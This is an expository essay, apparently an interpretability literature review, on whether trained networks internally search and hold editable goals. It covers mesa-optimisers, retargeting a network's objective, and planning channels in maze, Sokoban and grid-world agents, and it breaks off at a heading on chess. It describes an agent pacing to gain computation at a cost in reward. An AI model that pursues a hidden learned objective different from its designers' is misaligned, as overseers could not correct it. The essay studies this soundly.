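To find out what the network had learned, the researchers changed its attention weights, which control how much information each position in the input takes from the others, and noted which changes affected the answer. They then used activation patching to identify the information each important connection depended on. The evidence suggested an algorithm that merges paths. For each point, the network stores a set of other points that can be reached from it, and each layer joins these sets. If the network has stored that 3 is reachable from 1 and that 5 is reachable from 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for 1. At best, the distance covered doubles with each layer, from one step to two, four and eight, so a few layers can search many steps ahead.

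They found this algorithm in 92–99% of the examples they checked at each lookahead, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. The trained network comes close to meeting the three-part test. If it works out which points can be reached from 3 and which from 4, and chooses 3 because only 3 leads to the goal, it is comparing alternatives by where they lead. It can also pursue a different goal whenever the input names one. However, the check traced merges along the correct route, and the claim that the network performs the same computation for every point at once was a hypothesis. A more direct test would be to worsen the evaluation of one branch and leave the other alone.

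Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of different sizes, using 14 random initializations for each size and 236 million examples for each network. When the graphs had more than 40 points, fewer than 20% of the networks learned the task. Adding parameters didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 points, networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters showed no clear relation between parameter count and the amount of training needed to master the task.

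Writing out intermediate steps didn't solve the problem either. In one version, the network had to continue a written depth-first search. Three layers were enough to learn this, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more computation overall. Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn robust search through standard training, though they said that much larger models or a different training procedure might succeed. Their largest network was tiny compared with language models, so the experiments are weak evidence for such a broad prediction.

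Later work has shown that the training procedure matters a great deal. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) also found that training failed more often on larger graphs, but traced part of the difficulty to peculiarities of the star-shaped graphs it used. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied whether transformers learn to tell if two points in a graph are connected at all. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for graphs up to 3^L steps across. It learns the exact algorithm if most training graphs are within this limit, but graphs beyond the limit push it towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has.

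When Ye and colleagues restricted the training data in this way, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too. But the step limit can't fully explain why Saparov and colleagues' larger graphs were hard to learn, because eight layers would give a limit of 6,561 steps and none of their graphs came near that.

They had suggested starting with easier problems, and two papers from 2026 prove that this can work in simplified settings. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a transformer to find a goal in a branching tree. After training on one-level trees, it solves them almost perfectly, but its success falls exponentially on deeper ones. A second stage of training, on two-level trees, teaches it the rest of depth-first search, including how to back up, and it can then handle trees up to a much greater fixed depth. This stage changes only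 one part of the network.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives one reason network depth matters for depth-first search in written steps. For a dense graph of N points, a one-layer transformer needs an internal representation whose size grows at least as fast as N², whereas N log N is enough with two layers. For 1,000 points, ignoring constant factors, those sizes are a million and about 10,000. The paper proves that gradient training can find the two-layer solution, but only with a carefully balanced set of training graphs and a first layer that stays fixed. It also notes that large trained models seem to search approximately, using heuristics, rather than by the exact procedure in the proof.

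## Where goals should appear inside a network under each account

A network that searches needs a way to represent at least two options, a world model that predicts where each leads, and an objective to evaluate them by. If the objective is separate from the rest of the network, researchers should be able to edit it without affecting the network's skills. A network of trained responses needs only features that detect situations and link them to actions that earned reward in similar ones. Such a network, like the two-number policy at the junction, may have no part that researchers could identify as its goal.

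| Finding | If the network searches | If it uses trained responses | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the target's position | Expected | Expected if the response depends on that position | Fits both |
| Editing that position redirects the agent | Expected for any position the agent can reach | Expected, mainly for positions like those in training | Fits both |
| A probe reads a map of the surroundings | Expected | Possible, since responses can depend on walls | Fits both |
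| A probe reads the next few moves | Expected | Possible, since one move often makes the next predictable | Fits both |
| Features respond to particular situations that led to reward | Possible, as shortcuts for proposing plans | Expected | Fits both, but leans towards trained responses |
| Several candidate plans exist for one situation | Expected | Not expected | Search |
| Worsening one candidate's evaluation makes the network less likely to choose it | Expected | Not expected | Search |
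| Swapping the objective puts all the old skills to work for a new one | Expected if the objective is separate | Not expected if each target has its own features | Search, but only weakly |

An edit to a network can move its target or replace its objective. If the network then acts as though the cheese were in the other arm of the maze, the edit has changed its information, much as moving the real cheese would. If it heads for the exit instead, using the same knowledge of walls and routes, the edit has changed what it pursues. Even this second result wouldn't prove that the network uses search, since an engineer could also replace the objective of Demski's missile.

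### Retargeting the search

A separate objective would be useful to engineers because they could replace it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a method for this called "Just Retarget the Search". Engineers would first find the system's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions. They would then find the system's search process and set that concept as its objective.

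The proposal assumes that training gives the network both a usable concept of the right target and a general search process that will work towards any objective someone puts in. The first assumption relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. The network would have to be clean in Carlsmith's sense, with a goal slot that engineers can refill.

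If both assumptions hold, engineers set the objective themselves and no longer need to worry that training instilled the wrong one, though they still have to choose a good one. Wentworth thought the method too fragile for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that engineers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search was only partly formed.

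Rohin Shah doubted the second assumption. In the comments on Wentworth's post, he pointed out that a network limited to 10^15 operations can't examine 10^100 plans. It might examine ten, or even a million, and pick the best, but then most of the optimisation happens in generating those plans. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, and by that measure picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits. Choosing the best of a million accounts for 20 of them, so generating the million has to account for the other 312.

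Editing the objective would not change the routes a network proposes. Suppose a network proposes ten routes based on habits it learned in mazes where reaching cheese was rewarded, then picks the route that ends nearest its objective. If an engineer changes the objective from cheese to the exit, the network will still propose routes toward cheese and pick the one that ends closest to the exit, so it may never reach the exit.

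Wentworth replied that a system can generate its own rules of thumb by ignoring some constraints, and that many of these rules, such as straight-line distance in a maze, aren't specific to one goal. Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as a case where the rules wouldn't carry over to a new goal. Stockfish combines a search with evaluations tuned for winning. If someone wanted it to collect as many pawns as possible instead, the search would still run, but the evaluations and the stored endgame results would be useless.

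The disagreement narrowed once the two described the systems they had in mind. Shah had pictured a network that runs one search for one fixed objective, and he saw no reason training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts specific to that objective. Wentworth had pictured a search that the network calls repeatedly on different subproblems. Such a search has to accept many objectives, and engineers would retarget the network by changing only the outermost one. Shah agreed that this might work in a network like that, but he still expected real systems to depend mostly on skills tuned to their training, with search in a minor role. Wentworth also thought that someone who could read and edit an adult's brain could retarget the person's search, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human, while Shah thought this wouldn't be easy.

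### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Mini and colleagues believed in 2023 that they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network, namely the 11 cheese-tracking grids, or channels, described earlier. They also measured how well they could send the agent to places of their choosing. They took the cheese out of the maze, picked a square, and set the matching activation in one channel to +5.5. To measure the effect, they multiplied the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path to that square and took the nth root:

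score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of steps, so scores for long and short paths are comparable. Averaged over all open squares in 13-by-13 mazes, the score was 0.647 with the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 about 2.6%, though it could still arrive after a few wrong moves.

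Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests the network also tracks cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The edits became less effective farther from the path to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training.

Mini and colleagues also built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. In 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent there when added but changed little when subtracted. If the vectors controlled how strongly the network pursued each goal, one would expect adding and subtracting them both to have an effect. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the input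 image, so it may have changed the network's information about the maze rather than how strongly it pursued cheese.

The colour policy also has an editable target, so having one is weak evidence of search. We would expect responses trained on cheese in the corner to work less well far from it, but a planner with a second goal in the corner could produce the same results. The mazes also had no loops, so only one path led to any square and the network never had to choose between a short route and a long one. A more informative experiment would use mazes with loops, leave the cheese alone, and edit the activations that represent a wall far along one route. A network that evaluates routes should then choose differently where the routes split.

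### Looking for objectives in other small agents

*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) describes an attempt to retarget an agent trained on more varied tasks. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It earned reward for dozens of achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The researcher hoped that these tasks would encourage the agent to develop a single planning ability that could serve many goals.

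The first approach used linear probes to predict what the agent would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the agent's observation of the game, because the surroundings and inventory often make the next step obvious. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had learned didn't make the agent pursue other goals. The researcher concluded that the agent didn't seem to represent explicit goals. That goes a little too far, because the network could represent a goal in a form that linear probes miss, or calculate it from the observation and still use it.

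The second approach changed the parameters. The researcher trained copies of the agent on new rewards, for instance only for killing cows or only for making torches, while penalising large changes to the parameters. Copying the most-changed parameters, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, into the original agent was enough to make it do as well on the new task as the retrained copy. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped heavily. An agent that received the parameters for two tasks mostly pursued both.

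This is partial retargeting, but each new target required further training to produce the parameters to copy. Nobody found a part of the network where one could insert an arbitrary goal. The researcher thought the agent had "goal-conditioned reflexes", which training could strengthen or weaken separately, and no long-range reasoning that one could redirect. The results fit that description well, although the experiments didn't test whether the agent compared plans.

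Others have looked for the objective in the changes that retraining makes to a network. One researcher compared a network before and after training on a new reward, expecting most of the difference to lie in the objective. But retraining also alters the policy and possibly the world model, and the comparison didn't isolate anything that behaved like an objective. Another researcher rewarded a small agent alternately for picking up blue keys and purple keys. After some early training, it could switch to the current colour within 15 rounds of practice, much faster than it had first learned either task. The two tasks evidently shared skills, but these could equally be trained responses or a planner.

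### A language model in a grid world

The most thorough study of this kind combines behavioural tests, probes and edits on a language model. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through square grids towards a goal. The model received the whole grid as text, one token per cell, then wrote brief reasoning and chose one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. The researchers showed the whole grid because, in early tests with hidden cells, both this model and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen.

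They used A* to work out the best moves in each grid and counted how often the model made one. It did so 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, as every move was optimal in empty grids but only 66.6% were in the most maze-like ones. Both a planner that can look only a limited distance ahead and a rule that simply moves towards the goal would show this decline. The rule is perfect in an empty grid and fails more often as walls are added.

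Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a fixed habit such as preferring to move right. The colour policy would probably be unaffected by these changes too.

#### The useless key

In one set of grids, the model had to collect a key to open a door blocking its way, and it reached the goal every time. In a second set, the grids had the key but no door. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a third set, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in identical grids without a key. The preference for the path with the key would be clearer if we knew how often the model took that path in the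 grids without one.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully suppress this association. If so, its detours towards keys would be a trained response to something that is usually useful. But a planner that gave keys a small value of their own would make the same detours. The instructions also explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door, so the model may sometimes have misunderstood the task.

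#### Decoding the map

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations just before it began reasoning and again just before it gave its answer. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a cell's coordinates whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then applied the probe to every cell to produce what they call a cognitive map.

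A small neural network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with at most 39% for linear probes. It labelled the true goal cell correctly 83–99% of the time, but its maps were blurred because it also labelled many neighbouring cells as the goal. In the largest grids, only 7% of the cells labelled as the goal were correct, according to Arghal and colleagues' conference poster. The cell the probe rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one. The maps' accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, perhaps because the model had already chosen a move and no longer needed the layout.

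The researchers then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given its map. They calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

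On average, about 58% of the mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but the figure needs a comparison with chance. In open areas two of the four moves are often equally good, so a map with the goal slightly out of place will make some mistakes look right by accident. The match between moves and map was best in the most open grids, as one would expect if some of it were accidental. In most conditions the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did. Allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal raised the match further, but also let more moves count as correct.

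#### Decoding plans

A second probe used the same activations to predict the model's next ten moves. It predicted all ten at once, so it couldn't build a plan from its own earlier predictions. With activations recorded after reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. Activations from before reasoning were better for longer sequences. With these, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

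Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, because agents often move several steps in the same direction. If the model repeats its previous move 60% of the time, a probe that gets the first move right in 41.5% of cases and then predicts four repeats would get all five right in about 5.4%. Most of the apparent plan could therefore be information about the model's current direction. The probe was also trained only on moves the model went on to make, so it couldn't have found a route that the model evaluated and discarded.

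#### Editing the map

Arghal and colleagues also patched activations between pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the points where the map could be decoded with probes. Patching all the layers at once changed the move, but only at the tokens that described the grid or the token just before the answer.

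Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid, so its success is little evidence of a separate goal representation. Replacing them just before the answer may only insert a decision the model has already made. The single-layer failures could mean that the information is spread over many layers, as the researchers suggest, or that the model gets it from somewhere else when it chooses. No experiment has yet shown that the map the probes decoded guides the model's moves, whereas the cheese channels clearly influenced the maze agent's moves.

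### Whether goals are inside the network at all

Looking for a goal representation inside a network assumes that one exists there. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, dispute this assumption and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described more or less specifically. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in that maze fits all three.

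Two further arguments suggest that probing a network's internal states may not identify its goal. The first, multiple realisability, is that different networks can pursue the same goal through entirely different internal states, so a probe may find nothing they share. The second, externalism, is that what an agent's goal is depends partly on the world outside the agent. A mouse may seek cheese while representing only something yellow, so even complete knowledge of what is inside the mouse wouldn't reveal that the yellow things around it are cheese. Similarly, an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows it.

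Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clusters of points. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to identify a network's task from its parameters. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks don't directly encode goals.

The experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. The networks only sorted points, so they had no outcome to pursue. The probes read raw parameters instead of the activations that most interpretability studies examine, and parameters are hard to compare across networks. For example, ten units in a hidden layer can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, each giving a different list of parameters that computes the same function. A probe can fail on such lists even when running the networks on a few points would probably show that they behave differently.

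The argument from multiple realisability largely does not apply to causal editing, because each edit tests a single network. When Mini and colleagues raised an activation and the agent walked to the matching square, they showed that this activation affects where this agent goes. Another network might produce the same behaviour differently, and researchers would then have to repeat the work on it, but the first result would still hold.

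Externalism causes more trouble, because the edit doesn't show whether the channels stand for cheese or for something that looked like cheese in training. To find that out, researchers have to change the environment, as Langosco and colleagues did when they offered their agent a yellow gem. Retargeting has the same weakness. An engineer might find a concept that becomes active whenever users get what they intended, and make it the objective of a search. If those users always sounded pleased in training, the concept might instead track how pleased they sound, and the engineer couldn't discover the mistake by looking inside the network.

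However, whether a network searches doesn't depend on what we call its goal. Researchers could apply the three-part test without deciding whether the agent's goal is cheese or yellow things, but they would first need to find at least two candidates for the same situation. Nobody has found these in the maze network, the Craftax agent or GPT-OSS-20B. Networks that play Sokoban are a better place to try because researchers have used probes to find representations of plans in them.

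## Planning inside networks that play Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Most of the research uses levels with four boxes, four targets and an open area of at most 8 by 8 squares. The player pushes a box by walking into it and can't pull boxes. If a box goes into a corner that isn't a target, the player can't get it out and the level becomes unsolvable. A box in a narrow corridor can also block the player from reaching the side they need to push from. Because a move that looks like progress can make a level unsolvable long before the problem becomes visible, researchers use the game to study planning.

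### A model-free agent with time to compute

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the agent that most of this work examines, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. Its core is a stack of recurrent layers, which carry activations over from one move to the next. The agent runs the whole stack several times before each move, and each run is a "tick". The usual version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and three ticks, so nine layers of computation precede every move. If f is one run through the stack, s the stored activations and i the encoded picture of the board, then

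s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one number for every square of the board. A layer uses the same small sets of weights, called kernels, at every square. It updates the numbers at a square from those at that square and its eight neighbours, so information spreads about one square per layer, except through a shortcut that pools each channel over the whole board.

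Training uses the policy-gradient update from the junction example, with a learned estimate of future reward in place of the simple baseline. The agent receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for moving a box onto a target, −1 for moving a box off a target, and a small penalty for each step. Bush's project page, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, defines an explicit world model as anything designers introduce to approximate how the environment changes. The DRC has no explicit world model, so it is model-free by this definition, but training could still produce a world model inside it.

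### Waiting and pacing

Guez and colleagues tested for planning by measuring the networks' behaviour. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of test levels, while a recurrent network whose memory had no grid structure solved 74%. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, the DRC's performance fell by 3.5%. An earlier agent with a built-in simulator of future moves lost 34% in the same test.

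Guez and colleagues also made the trained DRC agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so it received the same picture repeatedly. It then did about 5% better on a set of harder levels, made up of levels that a weaker agent had failed ten times. The network without a grid-shaped memory didn't improve. This suggested that the DRC was working towards a solution over many ticks, though they didn't look at what the ticks computed.

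Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found one reason why waiting helps. In levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent also gained extra time to compute by walking in small loops without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of these early loops. When they replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than moving.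 The smaller the penalty, the more the agent waited, but the total time it spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant.

Training evidently favoured pacing because it gave the network more computation before acting. However, the agent could pace without comparing waiting with acting. A trained response that kept it walking until some route became strongly active would produce the same behaviour.

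### Reading future pushes from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself inside a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square, because what happens on a Sokoban square depends mainly on the squares next to it. They defined two concepts for each square. "Agent Approach Direction" is the direction in which the agent will next step onto that square, and "Box Push Direction" is the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

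These values depend on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so the researchers let it play 3,000 levels before labelling the positions. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels. Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. Baseline probes received the raw contents of the square instead.

The activation probes did far better than the baselines on both concepts in all three layers. When the probes received a patch of 3 by 3 squares, the baselines improved a lot but the activation probes barely improved, so the network stores information about a square's future at that square. In the Craftax agent, by contrast, probes on the observation had done as well as probes on the activations. The Sokoban baselines are weak, though, because a probe that receives nine squares has no information about a target six squares away. Beating them shows only that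 the network has combined information from distant squares. Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own agent, which predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened.

#### Paths that grow from both ends

Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, some paths grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that can save work by searching from both ends of a problem. With three options per step, searching five steps from each end covers 486 sequences, compared with 59,049 for searching ten steps from one end.

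In one hand-built level, the decoded plan at first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target. That route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. In other levels, walls appeared or vanished partway through and the plan changed to suit, much as a planner would respond to the wall in the T-shaped maze. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan. Over 1,000 levels, though, the decoded plans increasingly matched the agent's later behaviour during five waiting steps, which add 15 ticks.

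#### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by either route. In 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels, it could push one box to a target by either route. The agent normally took the short route.

A linear probe has a direction in activation space for each value it predicts. The researchers added the direction for "never" at squares along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. They repeated the test with random directions of similar size:

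| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Same, random directions | Box takes the long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely, so part of the effect in some layers may come from just disturbing the short route. The trained directions still did much better in every case, which shows that the stored plan guides the agent. Whether the agent evaluates routes remains open, because the edits changed the plan directly, and a network that only ever held one plan could respond the same way.

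Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard difficult levels, editing the network's activations at a single square. Changing the stored push direction produced the intended push 49.3% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three alternative directions that didn't obviously trap the box. Once they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better plan, so it was still recomputing its route as it played.

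#### When the plans appear in training

Bush and colleagues saved their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each saved version, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts and how many more of 1,000 harder levels the agent solved when given five waiting steps. Both measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from waiting only once the probes could read the concepts well. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the edits. In Taufeeque and colleagues' training run of two billion steps, most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million.

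### How the network builds a path

Probes can locate a plan in a network but don't show how the network constructs it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, worked out the construction in part by reading the weights of the agent from the 2024 study. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and labelled 75. Of these, 59 are "path channels", which hold future moves. Twenty of the path channels represent a box moving in a particular direction, ten represent the agent moving in a particular direction, and the rest combine several directions. High activation at a square in a box-right channel means the agent will push a box right from there. Eight other channels extract the next move from the plan and pass it to the output.

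Two boxes may need to cross the same square at different times in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover about ten to fifty steps ahead. If the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another down from it, a long-term channel holds "down" while the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After the agent pushes the first box right, the suppression ends and "down" moves into the short-term channel.

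#### Extending, turning and backing up

In a simplified example of how a path forms, a box in column 1 needs four pushes to reach a target in column 5, one from each of columns 1 to 4. Kernels that read the board activate the box-right channel near the box and near the target, say at columns 1 and 4. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then copy the activation one square forward from the box and one square back from the target, which fills columns 2 and 3 and joins the two ends. Some plan extension kernels extend a path in a straight line. Others create a turn by passing activation to the channel for a different direction. The turn kernels have smaller weights, so a path usually runs straight until a wall, box or target stops it by adding negative activation.

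The same kernels also undo mistakes. When a path runs into a wall, the negative activation there spreads back along the path and weakens it. If there was another branch at an earlier junction, it can then grow instead. This is a kind of backtracking, though the network doesn't return to a saved position as a depth-first search does.

Competing directions at one square inhibit each other in the short-term channels. In an example with invented numbers, each update multiplies a channel's activation by 1.2 and subtracts half of the other channel's activation. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, they go to 0.38 and 0.32, then 0.30 and 0.19, then 0.27 and 0.07, and on the fourth update "right" falls below zero because of its slightly lower start. The real network showed this pattern of inhibition in a level with two equally good routes for a box. Both routes were active at the first tick,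 and within about two moves only one remained.

#### Tests of the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the account by removing the memory of earlier moves from chosen channels. They replaced those channels' activations with what the network would compute from the latest observation alone. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut the rate by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

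When they set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero in the level with two equal routes, both routes stayed active. To test backtracking, they searched 512 levels for places where a path had collapsed next to a square with negative activation, and made that activation positive. The neighbouring part of the path then survived in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They suggest that negative activation also serves other purposes in short-term channels.

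The account also explained why the network, which had learned on small boards, failed on much larger ones, where its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the paths extend farther, so the network could solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide instead of 15. With a multiplier of 1.4, a path on a very large board could get stuck in a loop.

Four more agents, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. In the main agent, the inhibition between directions was in place after 19 million steps, less than 1% of training.

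### How much of this is search

The researchers have changed how they describe the network. In the May 2025 version of the earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had tried and failed to train a probe to read the value of a plan. The amount of waiting a level required also didn't correlate with how many positions an A* search examined.

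Their next paper had "finding a transition model and value function" in its title. A transition model is a kind of world model, and a value function estimates how good a state or plan is. In the text, however, they mostly called the network's mechanisms analogues of these. A later version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, dropped both terms from the title and claimed to have found only some components of a transition model.

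The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The extension kernels encode that a box moves one square when the agent pushes it, and the stopping signals encode that walls block it. But the network treats each box separately, and nobody has found it computing what the whole board would look like after a push, as a chess program does for each move it considers.

Whether the network has a value function is more doubtful. Activation along a path falls when the path hits a wall, and the network takes the path with stronger activation, so activation influences the choice as a value would. Taufeeque and colleagues tested what activation measures in a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both routes two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one, whose straight final stretch arrived with stronger activation. When they started the longer route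 three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The network thus takes whichever route connects sooner or more strongly. That is usually the shorter route, because activation spreads about one square at a time, but the activations don't seem to record length, even though every step reduces the reward.

The network clearly passes the first part of the three-part test for search, because two routes can be active for the same box at once. It partly passes the second, because it distinguishes routes that reach a target from routes that run into walls, which is a crude evaluation by result. The corridor example suggests that it can also detect some subtler problems, but nobody has traced how.

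The backtracking experiment comes closest to testing the third part, which requires the choice to depend on the evaluations. Removing negative activation from part of a path usually stopped the network from dropping that part, and in one case study the agent's plan then went through a wall. A cleaner experiment would leave two good routes in place, add negative activation only at the far end of one, and record how often the agent switches to the other. On present evidence, the DRC does a limited form of search, in which fragments of routes grow and compete in parallel. The evidence for search is much stronger here than for the maze network or GPT-OSS-20B.

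The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimiser is harder to accept. *Pacing outside the box*, a forum post about the earlier study, had already called it one, and Taufeeque and colleagues say their 2025 paper settles that such systems exist. The 2019 definition requires an objective that the system represents explicitly. The DRC has channels that mark the targets and activations that rank routes, but its preference for quick connections lies in the extension kernels. The same weights that generate a candidate route also determine how strongly it competes. In Carlsmith's terms this is fairly messy, and an engineer who wanted to change the agent's goal might find no single place to do so.

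### Beyond the grid

The DRC's architecture is unusually well suited to this algorithm, which spreads a path one square at a time. Its activations have the same layout as the board, each layer applies its own kernels to every square, and the agent runs the whole stack three times before each move. The layout also made the network easier to interpret, because a researcher can view a channel as a picture of the level.

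Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in DRC agents with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban without recurrence. Their preliminary probes found similar signs in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a ResNet contained a plan that influenced its moves. But all of these networks use convolution, which matches the spatial layout of the games. Neither group has shown that the ResNet uses the same extension and backtracking mechanisms, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

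Even in the DRC, the explanation is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label. The agent sometimes switches to another box before finishing with the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say what determines when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change its plan for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that similar work could find and correct the goals of language-model agents, if those agents search internally. This would be harder in a language model, because its activations don't form a map on which a researcher could see competing routes.

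## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The Sokoban agents could build up a path over several ticks and carry it from one move to the next. The network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has to choose each move in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, and its plans also have to account for an opponent. Researchers turn off the engine's external tree search and study only the policy network's output, because the full engine's strength isn't evidence of search inside the network.

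*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. A slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess without search. The network in the study is a good test because its developers built it to win at chess, whereas Saparov and colleagues trained their small transformers specifically to find routes through graphs.

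Leela's design also helps researchers see where it stores information. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the architecture behind Leela's transformers, which treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. To score a move, the output stage combines the final activations of the square the piece leaves with those of the square where it lands. Some other chess transformers read a list of the moves played so far, so none of their activations belong to a particular square. In Leela, a researcher can guess that information about a future move will be in the activations of the squares involved, and then test the guess.

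### Signs of a move that hasn't happened yet

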